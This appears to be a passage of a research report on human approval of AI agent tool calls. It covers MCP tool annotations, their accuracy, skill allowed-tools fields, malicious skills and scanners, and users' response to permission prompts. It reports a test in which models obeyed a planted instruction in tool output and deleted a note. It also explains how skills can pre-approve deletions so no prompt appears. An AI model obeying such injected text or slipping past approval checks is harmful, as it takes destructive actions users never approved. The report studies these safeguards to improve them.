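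Yao and colleagues also tested what can happen when no one has to approve a call. They connected five low-cost models to a test server through four of the SDKs and asked each to delete one note. The server's list of notes contained a planted instruction to delete another. Four of the models together deleted the second note in 479 of 960 runs, and the fifth did so in none of its 240. The test shows that an SDK's default settings leave the decision to make a call entirely to the model, but it doesn't show how often more expensive models would follow such an instruction.

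### What a different default would change

Yao and colleagues calculated how the results would change if hosts or servers behaved differently. These are the figures for the 25 open-source applications:

| Change | Destructive tools that run unapproved | Destructive tools that the server refuses | Flagged but non-destructive tools that produce a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
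| Every host relays elicitation requests | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
| Every host asks unless a tool is labelled read-only or non-destructive | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool refuses without a person's answer | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

Better support for elicitation would make little difference because so few servers use it. Making servers refuse calls would stop every unapproved one, but it would also make most destructive tools unusable in most of these applications. Yao and colleagues suggest letting a host declare that it obtains human approval, so that a server would need to refuse only the calls nobody had been asked to approve. The server would have to rely on the host's declaration, but this is less of a problem than it may seem because the user already relies on the host to send the right calls.

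Of the changes that leave the tools usable, requiring hosts to ask for approval unless a label marks the tool as safe has by far the largest effect. The unapproved share falls to 5.4% for both the 25 applications and all 41 hosts, because every host would follow the same rule. The rule works because most destructive tools have either no label or an accurate one, and hosts would ask in both cases.

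The drawback is a large increase in prompts. The 82.6% refers to tools that the program flagged as possibly destructive but the language models judged to be non-destructive, so it doesn't measure how many prompts a typical user would see in a day. Harmless tools that the program never flagged would also trigger prompts if their developers had left out the labels. Frequent prompts may lead people to read each one less carefully.

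In the remaining 5.4%, a destructive tool is labeled read-only or non-destructive. Some of these labels may have been applied in good faith, such as a non-destructive label on an email tool, because Yao and colleagues count sending a message as destructive. If hosts skipped the prompt only for read-only tools, they would ask for approval in these cases too, but they would also show even more prompts. The figure leaves out destructive tools that the program didn't flag. Including them raises the unapproved share to at least 10.6% across all 41 hosts.

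These estimates assume that developers keep their current labels. Developers currently gain nothing in most of these hosts by labelling a tool read-only, because the hosts don't require approval anyway. If every host began requiring approval for unlabelled tools, many developers would label their harmless ones, which would reduce the number of prompts. Some would probably also label a tool like delete_contact read-only, and the share of unapproved actions would rise again.

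## How many tools are labelled, and how often the labels are right

If hosts asked about every tool without a safe label, the number of prompts people would see would depend on how many authors supply labels. Two studies counted labels in the summer of 2026, one on servers that hosts reach over the internet and one on servers that run on the user's own computer. Researchers know far less about whether the labels are accurate.

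### Two counts of labelled tools

Trofimov and Novikov based their census on a full copy of the official MCP registry, made on 27 July 2026. It listed 18,688 distinct servers, and 9,234 of them had a remote address. They requested a list of tools from each of these 9,234 servers, without signing in or calling any tool. Only 4,838 servers returned any tools, and nearly all the others failed to connect.

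Of the 98,291 tools in the census, 26.0% had no annotations. But 45% of the tools came from a single publisher, io.github.pipeworx-io, which sets all four hints on every tool it offers. Without that publisher, the unlabelled share rises to 47.2%. This second figure is probably closer to what a user will see, since few people are likely to get almost half their tools from one source.

Many of the labels give no information about danger. Authors set destructiveHint on 65.8% of the tools, but most of these tools are also labelled read-only, which makes the hint meaningless. Only 12.9% of tools have a destructiveHint that applies, and 3.1% are labelled destructive. Without the big publisher, the figures are similar, at 11.7% and 3.2%.

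Probably far more than 3.1% of tools can do damage. Yao and colleagues listed every tool in 40 code repositories and classed 319 of the 1,519 (21%) as destructive. They used a broad definition that includes sending messages, and they sampled different servers, so the difference between 3.1% and 21% doesn't measure how often labels are wrong.

It also has an innocent explanation. Under the protocol's defaults, an unlabelled tool already counts as destructive. The maintainers' post on the Model Context Protocol blog advises authors to mark read-only tools as read-only, additive tools as non-destructive and closed-domain tools as closed. It doesn't advise them to mark dangerous tools as destructive, so an author who follows the list exactly will never publish a destructive label. A host that asks only about tools labelled destructive would then miss dangerous tools from authors who followed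 this advice.

The second count covers servers that people download and run themselves. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026), an independent researcher, drew 400 servers at random from 7,258 active ones distributed through npm, a repository of JavaScript packages. He tried to start each server once, without supplying passwords or repairing anything. Only 195 started, and 58.8% of their 2,766 tools had no annotations.

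Afsar had also run the same program on 24 hand-picked reference and popular servers, where 41.5% of tools were unlabelled. He concludes that hand-picked samples make labelling look more common than it is. But popularity alone doesn't guarantee labels, since more than 80% of tools had none in the 100 popular GitHub servers that Shi, Fu and colleagues studied.

In the random draw, 72 servers had labels on all of their tools and the other 122 had labels on none. An earlier run included four partly labelled servers, so these exist but seem to be rare. Authors apparently decide once for a whole server whether to label its tools. If the address-book company decided against labels, a host that asks about unlabelled tools would interrupt the user for search_contacts as well as delete_contact.

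Authors who label their tools usually label some differently from others. In the census, 76.7% of the servers with several tools and at least one hint used more than one combination of hint values. But the distinctions are coarse, since a single combination covered 79.4% of the tools on the median labelled server.

Both counts probably miss some of the tools that matter most. In Afsar's draw, 53 servers would not start without a password or key, and such servers are more likely to reach an email account or a paid service. Only about half of the remote servers responded to the census. Neither count describes the directories run by Anthropic and OpenAI, which require effect labels.

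The figure for remote servers may matter more in future. Afsar compared two copies of the registry made 39 days apart and found that servers available only over the internet had grown from 42.6% to 49.7% of the total, overtaking those that people install. Outsiders usually can't read the code behind a remote server, so its labels are harder to check.

### What three approval rules would do with these labels

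The census is detailed enough to estimate how many tools would produce an approval prompt under three of the rules a host might follow.

| Labels on the tool | Share of tools | Ask only if destructive | Ask unless read-only or non-destructive | Ask unless read-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | Runs | Asks | Asks |
| Some, but no destructiveHint | 8.2% | Runs | Depends | Depends |
| Read-only, with a meaningless destructiveHint | 52.8% | Runs | Runs | Runs |
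| Non-destructive | 9.8% | Runs | Runs | Asks |
| Destructive | 3.1% | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| Share of tools that produce a prompt | | 3.1% | 29.1% to 37.3% | 38.9% to 47.1% |

At least one hint appears on 74.0% of tools and destructiveHint appears on 65.8%, so by subtraction, 8.2% have only other hints. A destructiveHint that applies appears on 12.9% of tools. It marks 3.1% of all tools as destructive and, by subtraction, 9.8% as non-destructive.

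The first rule requires review of only the 3.1%. The second also covers the tools with no labels, which brings the total to at least 3.1% + 26.0% = 29.1%. The third adds the non-destructive tools, for a total of at least 29.1% + 9.8% = 38.9%.

The ranges come from the 8.2% of tools with some hint but no destructiveHint. If such a tool is labelled read-only, it runs without a prompt under all three rules. Otherwise, the protocol treats it as destructive by default, and the second and third rules require a prompt. Trofimov and Novikov don't report how many of these tools are labelled read-only, so anywhere from none to all of the 8.2% could produce a prompt. Adding the full 8.2% gives the upper limits of 37.3% and 47.1%.

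With the large publisher's tools excluded, the first rule still requires a person to review calls to only 3.2% of tools, compared with 50.4% to 65.5% under the second rule and 58.9% to 74.0% under the third.

Under the second rule, only about one in ten of the tools that produce a prompt is labelled destructive. The rest produce one because a label is missing. Someone who sees such a prompt mostly learns that the tool's author left a field blank, which is a poor reason for an interruption. Authors can fix this by labelling their harmless tools, but that helps only if the labels are right.

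Each published tool counts once in these percentages, however often people use it. If the most popular tools have labels, a typical user would see fewer prompts than you would expect from the percentages.

### What researchers have checked

No published study seems to have taken a large sample of labelled tools and compared each label with what the tool does. Trofimov and Novikov recorded only what servers declare, and Afsar recorded only whether labels were present.

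The closest thing to a measure of label accuracy is a by-product of Yao and colleagues' work, because the tools behind their 5.4% figure are destructive tools with safe labels. Their estimates for all destructive tools, including those their program failed to flag, allow a rough comparison. About 20% have a destructive label and no confirmation step on the server, while at least 10.6% have a label that would let a host skip the prompt. That is around one misleading label for every two accurate ones, but the ratio is very uncertain because the 20% could plausibly be anything from 6% to 44%. Tool authors may also have applied some of the misleading labels in good faith.

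Any audit would first have to settle which tools are destructive, which is difficult even with a written definition and access to the code. The two language models that coded Yao and colleagues' sample had both, but they agreed on whether a tool was destructive for only 89% of tools, compared with 95% for how a server confirms an action. The human annotators applied a stricter standard, and using it throughout would remove about 12% of the tools classed as destructive.

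In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues at Fudan University (2026) tested whether the text that developers publish about their tools matches the code. They collected 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers and compared each tool's name, inputs and written description with its implementation, except for 2,170 tools that had no description.

Their program starts from the function that runs when a model calls the tool and follows calls to the project's own functions up to three levels deep. It also notes sensitive operations such as web requests. It then gives a language model the code and the description in two separate prompts, one to judge whether they are consistent and the other to judge whether they are inconsistent. If the two judgments conflict, the model weighs both explanations in a third prompt.

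The wording of the prompt makes a big difference. On 400 tools that the researchers checked by hand, the first prompt alone caught 47% of the real mismatches. The second caught all of them, but about a fifth of its alarms were false. The three prompts together caught 97%, and 96% of their alarms were correct.

The program found mismatches in 1,907 tools, or 9.93% of all the tools and 11.2% of those with a description. At least one mismatch appeared on 35% of the servers. A small group of 183 servers, each with three or more mismatches, accounted for 60% of the total.

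The true rate may be somewhat higher. Half of the hand-checked tools were ones the program had flagged and half were ones it had passed, and the check found eight false alarms and five misses. In the full collection, the program passed about eight times as many tools as it flagged, so each miss represents more tools than each false alarm. Scaling up both kinds of error gives around 2,200 mismatches, or 13% of the tools with a description. This estimate is rough because it is based on only five misses.

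About three quarters of the mismatches concern what the tool is for. The most common type, 35.4% of the total, is a description that overstates what the code does. The other quarter are side effects the description leaves out, such as changing stored data, sending data elsewhere or using a lot of computing power.

Some of the cases bear directly on human review. According to one tool's description, the user had to approve an order before it went to a trading exchange, but the code sent the order straight away. Another tool was described as running SQL queries "safely", but it ran any command and saved the changes. A third was supposed to convert PDF files locally, but it uploaded them to an outside service.

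The researchers didn't test annotations, so 9.93% is not an estimate of how many are wrong. If the address-book company described delete_contact as "Permanently deletes a contact" and labelled it read-only, the tool would pass because its description is accurate. A tool that claims to search files on the computer and in the cloud, but only searches the computer, would fail even if its read-only label were correct. The undeclared side effects are the most relevant part, since a tool that changes something shouldn't be labelled read-only, but the researchers didn't check how those tools were labelled.

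At least a tenth of the tool descriptions don't match the code, even though models rely on them whenever they choose a tool. Authors probably don't take more care over the labels, which are four optional fields that most open-source hosts ignore.

Ordinary security scanners don't seem to help much in finding inaccurate descriptions. Of the 197 mismatches that Shi, Zhang and colleagues confirmed by hand, the scanner Agent Scan flagged 50 and MCP-Shield flagged 21. Their makers designed them to look for other problems, but a directory that relied on such scanners would miss most inaccurate descriptions, and perhaps most inaccurate labels too.

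### When honest developers disagree

Some labels are hard to get right because people disagree about what they mean. OpenAI rejected two ChatGPT apps partly because their annotations didn't appear to match what the tools did. The apps' developers had very similar tools but reached opposite conclusions about how to label them.

In *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, Hyunje_kim describes a tool that creates a session (a temporary record that later requests can refer to) on the company's own server. The developer had labelled the tool read-only and guessed that this was the mistake, since the tool creates something. The developer planned to relabel it as a tool that writes but is neither destructive nor open-world. Nobody who replied confirmed the guess.

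In *Understanding the rejecting conditions on a ChatGPT App*, ManuelDario asked about a tool that fetches a link to a payment page. The tool may create a session with the payment company, but it doesn't place an order or charge anyone, and the user has to complete the purchase separately. A representative on the forum recommended the read-only label, reasoning that the tool doesn't create or change any data.

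A strict reading of the rules seems to contradict that advice. OpenAI's guide for server developers reserves the read-only label for tools that cannot change state, and creating a session changes state. But very few tools would qualify under that reading, because servers routinely log the requests they receive. Shi, Zhang and colleagues illustrate their paper with a weather tool that stores the city in a usage history, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service. A user might well want to know about this data use, but probably doesn't want a prompt before every forecast.

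It would make more sense to ask whether the change matters to anyone. A payment session that nobody completes doesn't affect the user, so the representative's answer is reasonable in practice even if it doesn't fit the definition.

The advice in the two threads also differs on openWorldHint. Someone who replied to Hyunje_kim, apparently from OpenAI's side of the process, admitted that the hint "isn't super well-defined". They said a tool is open-world if people other than the user can see its effects, so posting a Slack message counts but updating the user's own daily digest doesn't. The representative who advised ManuelDario said to use the hint for any tool that connects to something outside the local sandbox, such as another company's service.

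These two definitions classify a web search tool differently. It is closed-world under the first, because nobody else sees the search, and open-world under the second. OpenAI's guide gives web search as an example of an open-world tool.

The written rules have changed too. In April 2026, OpenAI's submission guidelines required the open-world hint on any tool that interacts with external systems or accounts. The current definition exempts tools limited to a private account. Without any change to its code, a non-destructive tool that adds a contact to a hosted address book could therefore go from open-world to closed-world and no longer trigger a prompt in Codex CLI.

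Developers also struggle to find out which label OpenAI objected to. In the replies to OpenAI's *App Submission Flow Improvements Roundup*, a developer on a fourth rejection complained about having to guess which annotation was wrong and then wait one to two weeks after each attempt. OpenAI's staff told developers to reply to the rejection email for details, but some of the replies bounced until OpenAI fixed its email settings. In *App rejected*, ablestyle learned that the problem was destructiveHint and fixed it, but was then rejected again without being given a reason.

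ManuelDario, after five rejections, set every tool to open-world and assumed that this had been the problem.

### Why a developer might choose the wrong label

The most obvious reason to mislabel a tool as read-only is to let people use it without confirmation prompts. In *MCP Annotations Being Ignored*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, two developers reported that ChatGPT asked for confirmation on every call to tools they had labelled read-only. One called it "really tedious". They described their tools as harmless queries, so they had a fair complaint. But a developer whose tool does make changes could remove the same prompts in many hosts by editing one field.

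Missing labels, by contrast, usually reflect a lack of interest. Leaving them out takes no effort, and it has no downside in a host without an approval step. According to the Model Context Protocol blog, developers who build autonomous agents tend to regard confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxing, so they have little use for labels that mainly control confirmation prompts. Businesses that adopt MCP want more annotations than currently exist. How carefully an author labels a tool may depend on which group the author hopes to serve.

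Directory review can push developers to label tools too cautiously. If a rejection sets them back two weeks and doesn't identify the tool at fault, they may sensibly choose the most cautious value for every label. This is safer than a false read-only label, but it makes the labels less useful. Once every tool on a server is labelled open-world, a host can't use the hint to tell a private lookup from a web search. Users also get extra prompts.

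The most common combination of labels in the census is read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world. It covers 39.9% of all tools, but only 7.3% when the large publisher is excluded. That publisher may have copied one set of labels to every tool because it was the easiest way to fill in the form. The labels may still be accurate, since a company with thousands of lookup tools could truthfully label them all the same way. Trofimov and Novikov draw no conclusions about what tool authors intended.

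A template can lead to false labels when the server changes. Suppose the address-book company starts with ten search tools that share one set of read-only labels, and a new programmer adds delete_contact by copying the code for search_contacts. The new tool is then labelled read-only by mistake. Something similar seems to happen with descriptions. On servers with more than one mismatch, 66% of the inconsistent tools have that server's most common type of mismatch, and Shi, Zhang and colleagues suggest that shared habits and code templates spread the errors.

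### What audits of phone labels suggest

App stores have relied on developers' declarations for much longer, and researchers have compared these declarations with what the apps do. In *Android Permissions Demystified* (2011), Felt, Chin and colleagues at Berkeley built a program that works out which permissions an app's code needs. They ran it on 940 Android apps and found that about a third requested permissions they didn't use. The developers generally seemed to try to request only what they needed, but sometimes failed because Android's documentation was poor.

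MCP has the same documentation problem as Android, and even people advising developers define openWorldHint in different ways. But MCP labels probably don't err in the same direction as Android permissions. Android enforces permissions, which gives unsure developers a reason to request more, while nothing pushes an MCP tool's author to declare everything the tool does.

Privacy labels are a closer comparison, because a phone doesn't enforce them. Since December 2020, Apple has required developers to state in its App Store what data their apps collect. Koch, Wessels and colleagues, in *Keeping Privacy Labels Honest* (2022), recorded the network traffic of 1,687 iPhone apps and found that at least 276 of them (16%) sent data that their labels didn't declare.

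Google's data safety section plays the same role for Android apps. Mozilla's *See No Evil* (2023) compared the labels of 40 popular apps with their privacy policies and found discrepancies in nearly 80%. That figure is harder to interpret, because companies often write policies that allow more data collection than their apps carry out. Neither percentage is much help in estimating how many MCP annotations are wrong, but both suggest that software makers often under-declare when they label their own products and nothing blocks the behavior they leave out.

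A false label also has different consequences on a phone. Shi, Zhang and colleagues note that people read the disclosures for mobile apps and can sometimes make up for a bad one with their own judgement, whereas a model acts on a tool's description directly. The difference is even greater for annotations, because a false read-only label can let an agent delete a contact without anyone's approval, while a person misinformed by a false privacy label still decides whether to install the app.

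An audit of annotations looks feasible for servers with public code, because Yao and colleagues' models have already judged from code whether tools are destructive, and the human annotators mostly agreed with them. Remote servers are harder to audit because researchers can't watch a company delete a record from its own database the way they can watch data leaving a phone. They would have to open a test account, call each tool labelled read-only and check whether anything in the account had changed. Anthropic's reviewers already run every tool on the connectors they verify, so Anthropic is well placed to publish how often the labels are wrong.

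## Skills and plugins, which are packaged and reviewed differently

An audit of annotations would leave out skills, which don't have any. According to Agent Skills' *Specification*, a skill's main file, SKILL.md, opens with up to six fields, followed by instructions for the agent in ordinary prose. Authors must supply a name and a description, and can add a licence, a note on what software the skill needs, custom metadata and a list of allowed tools. The format has no field for a subject category or an effect label.

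When a session starts, the agent loads only the name and description of each skill. If a task seems to match, it loads the full instructions and opens extra files only as needed. Suppose the address-book company publishes a skill called tidy-contacts, with instructions to find duplicate entries and remove them. The skill can't delete anything by itself. The agent reads it and calls search_contacts and delete_contact on the company's server, just as it would if the user had typed the same instructions. The host receives ordinary tool calls, so the label on delete_contact has the same effect as it would without the skill.

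Leaving effect labels out of the format is reasonable, since what the instructions do depends on the tools the agent has. But many agents also have a shell, a single tool that runs any command, and a label on it is as uninformative as one on execute_sql.

Skills can also include scripts for the agent to run. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, collected 238,180 skills from three directories and GitHub. They found at least one script in 44.1% of the skills on ClawHub, the directory for the OpenClaw agent, and in 12% to 16% of those from the other sources. Anthropic's *Skills for enterprise* rates scripts as a high concern because they run with full access to the agent's environment.

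### What the allowed-tools field does

The name "allowed-tools" suggests that the agent may use no other tools, but the specification describes the field as a list of "pre-approved tools the skill may use", which could also mean only that the agent may use these without asking. The specification also calls the field experimental and states that support may vary between hosts. Willison (2025) called the standard "quite heavily under-specified" the day after it came out.

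According to Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, the field pre-approves the listed tools in Claude Code, so the agent can use them without a prompt during the turn that invokes the skill. The field doesn't restrict other tools, which remain available under the user's normal settings. The approval ends when the user sends another message, but the skill's instructions stay in the conversation.

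An author needs a different field, disallowed-tools, to remove tools. Anthropic added this field for Claude Code, but it isn't part of the standard, and Claude's web app and Anthropic's API both reject uploaded skills that contain it. An author who wants one file to work everywhere can therefore pre-approve tools but has no field for ruling them out.

For example, someone might publish a skill called project-tidy that sorts the files in a project and deletes temporary ones. A directory lists it under "productivity". Its allowed-tools line covers every shell command that starts with "rm", the standard command for deleting files. If a user installs the skill and asks Claude Code to tidy a folder, Claude Code could delete files without prompting the user first.

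Without that line, Claude Code would normally stop before the first deletion and show the command, and the user might notice that it names a folder of signed contracts. With the line, the command matches the pre-approved pattern and runs immediately. If the user then sends another message and the agent tries to delete something else, Claude Code asks for approval again, unless the agent has re-invoked the skill.

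Whoever wrote project-tidy may only have wanted to spare people twenty prompts about temporary files, but the model can still misjudge which files are temporary. People can't learn about the skipped prompts or this risk from the "productivity" heading, which Claude Code never reads.

A careful author could pre-approve much less. For example, a chart-drawing skill in Anthropic's documentation pre-approves only its own script. A reviewer can read that script and see what the approval covers, which is impossible with a pattern that matches every deletion.

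Claude Code is stricter about approvals that users save themselves than about those a skill's author grants. According to Anthropic, a prompt offers "don't ask again" only if it can show everything that choice would allow. A skill's author, however, can pre-approve a whole family of commands in a file the user may never open.

Claude Code shows a dialog asking whether the user trusts a project folder, and it won't load a plugin from the project's skills folder until the user accepts. But it applies the allowed-tools line of the project's skills without that acceptance, even in an unattended run. Anthropic advises people to read those lines before running Claude Code in someone else's project. That is good advice, but requiring acceptance for those lines too would be a more reliable safeguard.

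Another Claude Code field, disable-model-invocation, stops the model from starting a skill on its own, so the user has to ask for it by name. Anthropic recommends it for skills with side effects, such as releasing software or sending a Slack message. Who started the action also matters in Felt and colleagues' rule for phone permissions. Like disallowed-tools, this field isn't in the standard.

On 22 October 2026, Anthropic transferred the skills standard to the Agentic AI Foundation, a neutral body that also hosts MCP (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Engineers from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other companies will maintain the standard as individuals, and they could settle what allowed-tools means. Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026) reports that more than 70 agent platforms support the format, and that developers have published a million skills, with nearly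 280 million installations. Anthropic has proposed a roadmap of versioned releases, a formal process for proposals, and security guidance for people who write and install skills. The announcement mentions neither an effect label nor a clearer definition of allowed-tools.

### How two directories sort and check skills

ClawHub hosts the skills it lists, and had 18,412 of them in March 2026. Skills.sh had 86,800 that month and links to skills on GitHub. According to Holzbauer and colleagues, Skills.sh adds a skill when someone downloads it with the site's command-line tool and has usage reporting turned on. Authors don't have to submit anything, so there is no obvious moment for a person to examine a skill before it is listed.

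OpenClaw's *ClawHub* (2026) says that people find skills on ClawHub through search, tags and signs of usage. OpenClaw's *Security + Moderation* says a listing may show stars, downloads and installations, among other things. Popularity seems to be a weak sign of safety. On Skills.sh, 19% of all skills were flagged by at least one of the site's scanners, compared with 16% of skills with more than 1,000 installations and 21% of skills from projects with more than 1,000 GitHub stars.

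OpenClaw's *Security Audits* distinguishes between the risk level and the audit status that ClawHub gives each skill or plugin release. The risk level (low, medium or high) mainly describes how much power the release has when used as intended. The audit status is guidance for the user. "Pass" means the audit found nothing above low risk, "Review" means the user should read the findings before installing, "Warn" means the user should be extra cautious, and "Malicious" means the user shouldn't install the release. A skill that publishes posts might get medium risk and "Review" without being malicious.

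The risk level is the closest thing to an effect label on a skill. ClawHub assigns it, so an author can't declare their own skill harmless. But one level covers the whole release, so it doesn't show whether a particular action is a search or a deletion. The "Review" level does prompt a human check, but the user has to do it and may not be able to judge the findings.

ClawHub mainly checks whether a skill's name, description, requested access and contents fit together. Google Play takes a similar approach to sensitive permissions. The project-tidy skill openly deletes files, which fits its purpose, so it might well get "Review" with medium risk. A newer version of OpenClaw's *Security Audits* names SkillSpector, Tencent's A.I.G and VirusTotal as outside scanners that supply evidence. ClawHub's own system, ClawScan, combines their findings with its reading of the files.

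ClawHub's moderation mostly begins with reports or severe findings. According to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, signed-in users can report malicious listings, misleading metadata and undeclared permissions. After a severe finding, ClawHub can put a listing or its publisher on hold and hide the content until someone resolves the issue. It can lift the hold if the finding was false. It applies some penalties automatically, including those against publishers who still look abusive after a warning. A skill can change after a directory has checked it, so a clean audit or a lifted hold may not apply to its current contents.

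### How many skills are harmful

Published rates of security problems in skills range from more than a quarter to less than one in a thousand, mostly because researchers count different things. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) examined 31,132 skills collected from two marketplaces in December 2025. Holzbauer and colleagues quote its finding that 26.1% had a security vulnerability, such as a weakness that could expose data. A vulnerability can be an honest mistake, so this figure doesn't measure how many skills were built to cause harm.

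Malicious skills are much rarer. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) confirmed malicious skills by their behaviour. For *MalSkills* (2026), two researchers with security experience examined every skill the detector flagged across seven registries. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) had people review a sample of flagged skills from three marketplaces. For that paper, the table counts skills that hid a harmful function behind a legitimate one and excludes openly offensive tools for security research.

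| Study | Skills scanned | Confirmed malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |
| *MalSkills* | About 150,000 | 400 | 0.27% |
| *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* | 134,934 | 82 | 0.06% |

These shares are minimums because each study could confirm only the skills it had selected for inspection and missed any that a directory had already removed. Even if the true rate were several times higher, it would still be far below 26%.

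An average also doesn't show how unevenly malicious skills are spread. *Do Not Mention This to the User* attributed 54.1% of the activity it studied to a single actor. *MalSkillBench* (2026) collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, most of which came from a few large campaigns. *Technical Report* (2026), by the security company Snyk, confirmed 76 malicious skills, counting copies separately if they had a new name or author. It noted that attackers often upload many skills at once.

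One directory can therefore be much more dangerous than average for a while. Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026) cites a Koi Security audit that found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 on ClawHub in February, or 12%, compared with 0.27% in the broadest study.

### How often scanners are wrong

The scanners that skill directories use flag far more skills than researchers have confirmed as malicious. Holzbauer and colleagues compared the scanners on ClawHub and Skills.sh with a scanner from Cisco and with their own method, which used the language model GPT-5.3.

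| Scanner | Share of ClawHub skills flagged | Share of Skills.sh skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw's scanner | 41.9% | Not used |
| VirusTotal | 36.2% | Not used |
| Agent Trust Hub | Not used | 13.8% |
| Snyk | Not used | 7.7% |
| Socket | Not used | 3.8% |
| The researchers' GPT-5.3 method | 38.8% | 27.3% |
| Cisco | 16.7% | 14.0% |

Some of the gap between the directories may be real, since the two tools that ran on both flagged more skills on ClawHub, where scripts are more common. But the scanners also gave different results for the same skills. On Skills.sh, 27,111 skills were checked by all five tools that covered the directory. At least one tool flagged 8,402 of these skills; 72% of those were flagged by only one tool, and 33 were flagged by all five.

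A scanner may also flag a skill because of sloppy packaging. ClawHub's *ClawScan security* (2026) shows a "suspicious" verdict on a skill for searching documentation because its metadata left out some requirements and one file was missing. This single case can't show how often that happens.

Even a good scanner would produce mostly false alarms when so few skills are malicious. Suppose two skills in a thousand are malicious, and a scanner catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Out of 100,000 skills, it would flag 190 malicious ones and 4,990 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in 27 would be correct. The detector in *MalSkills* did much better, with 400 correct alarms out of 620, but it flagged only about 0.4% of the skills it scanned.

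The directories' scanners flag more skills than a human reviewer could easily read. OpenClaw's scanner flagged 5,973. On Skills.sh, having people review only the skills that at least two tools flagged would cut the number from 8,402 to 2,370, but it could miss malicious skills that only one scanner had found.

Holzbauer and colleagues used context to narrow down the skills that both the Cisco scanner and their GPT-5.3 method rated as high risk. They had a language model compare each skill with the documentation and code of the project around it, because a command that looks alarming alone may be normal in a project for managing servers. Of 2,887 cases, only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. The analysis cost about a cent per skill, which a directory could easily afford.

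That result is probably too reassuring. The model read only short extracts from each project, and the sample left out ClawHub, which doesn't link its skills to GitHub projects. Of the 121 cases that got low scores for how well the project supported the skill, at least 106 aren't among the 15. Two people checked 18 of the flagged projects by hand and judged all of them benign, but with so few checked, as many as about 15% of flagged projects could still be malicious. The study gives good reason to doubt most flags, but 0.52% isn't a reliable estimate of how many are right.

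Scanners miss malicious skills too. *MalSkills* found 262 previously undisclosed ones in three registries that already had security checks. OpenClaw's *ClawScan* (2026), a public program, runs several scanners together and measures their results against benchmarks, so outsiders can now test some scanners.

### Who gets the scan

Companies also share skills and plugins internally, and whether anyone scans them for malware can depend on the company's subscription plan. Novaknown reported in November 2026 that Anthropic scans them only on its Enterprise plan, and Anthropic's own pages largely confirm this. Its *Release notes* record a plugin marketplace for Team and Enterprise plans in February and a security scan for Enterprise plans in August. *Get started with skill and plugin scanning* still lists the scan as an Enterprise feature. The scan has been on by default since October for Enterprise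 organisations that hadn't chosen a setting.

Plugins that developers submit to Anthropic's public directory go through a review, so Novaknown's article is too broad when it says that only Enterprise customers' add-ons are checked. The Enterprise scan covers third-party skills and plugins that an organisation's own members upload or edit. The lack of this scan on other plans is still a serious gap for small companies. According to Novaknown, Anthropic sells the Team plan to groups of 2 to 150 people, but Enterprise requires at least 20 seats.

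If a skill passes the scan, it installs without any message. If the result is "warn", users have to acknowledge a caution banner before they can use the skill. If it is "fail", Claude blocks the skill unless an owner or an authorised manager allows it. That permission applies only to that version, and Claude scans the next one.

Enterprise customers don't get complete coverage either. The scan skips skills the organisation had before the scan was turned on, skills people create with Claude, and uploads through Anthropic's API. If a plugin bundles a skill with the address-book server, Claude scans the skill but not the server. Organisations that use Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy law don't get the scan at all, although they may hold some of the most sensitive data.

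The scan looks for skills built to misuse their access. Anthropic warns that the scan won't catch a skill that isn't malicious but does something unintended. The project-tidy skill could therefore pass the scan and keep removing the prompt that appears before every deletion.

Anthropic tells companies to review skills by hand for anything the scan doesn't cover. Its checklist includes reading every file, running the scripts in an isolated environment, and listing the commands that the skill's instructions tell Claude to use. Anthropic also recommends that authors not review their own skills. The checklist doesn't mention allowed-tools, even though that field can determine whether anyone sees a command before it runs. Novaknown reports that administrators on Team plans can see the names of skills their employees create but can't open the files. These administrators are the most likely reviewers,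 but they would first have to ask the author for a copy.

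## What people do when a prompt appears

A prompt counts as a review only if the user reads it, understands it and is willing to refuse. Someone who clicks "allow" on delete_contact without checking whose contact it is has not reviewed the action, even if the tool's label is accurate. Researchers have studied responses to phone permission screens and browser warnings since the early 2010s, and in 2026 several teams tested approval prompts in agents. People ignore some prompts almost completely and obey others most of the time.

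### Permission screens on phones

In early versions of Android, users saw an app's permissions once, on the last page before installation, and could accept them all or cancel. For *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 users online in September 2011 and, the next month, watched 25 others find and install an app in a laboratory. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions during an installation. In the laboratory group, 42% didn't know the permissions existed.

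Few survey respondents understood the permission warnings. Each respondent saw three warnings and had to pick out what each one let an app do, and only 3% got all three right. Some questions tested whether people could tell permission to read data from permission to change it, for example whether an app that can read calendar events can also edit them. People need to make the same distinction to understand a read-only label.

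Still, a minority used the screens well. In the laboratory, 20% of participants knew about the permissions and understood them reasonably well, and 20% could describe a time when permissions had made them cancel an installation. Felt and colleagues suggest that such people could protect others by writing reviews. That makes sense for an app, because everyone installs the same one, but it wouldn't help a user deciding whether to let an agent delete a contact, because nobody else sees that call.

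The install screen also appeared too early, before the user had seen the app do anything. In *Android Permissions Remystified*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) studied what people would have chosen with more context. They lent 36 people modified phones for a week. The phones logged apps' use of permissions and took occasional screenshots when an app used one of twelve permissions that the 2012 decision rule would reserve for run-time prompts. Afterwards, participants looked at the screenshots and said whether they had expected the access and whether they would have wanted to block it.

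At least 80% of participants wanted to block at least one request, and overall they wanted to block over a third of the requests. Their answers depended mainly on how private they considered the data and whether they understood why the app needed it. In one screenshot, the music app Spotify was scanning for Wi-Fi networks while the participant played Solitaire. Little on the screen would have explained a prompt about Wi-Fi at that moment.

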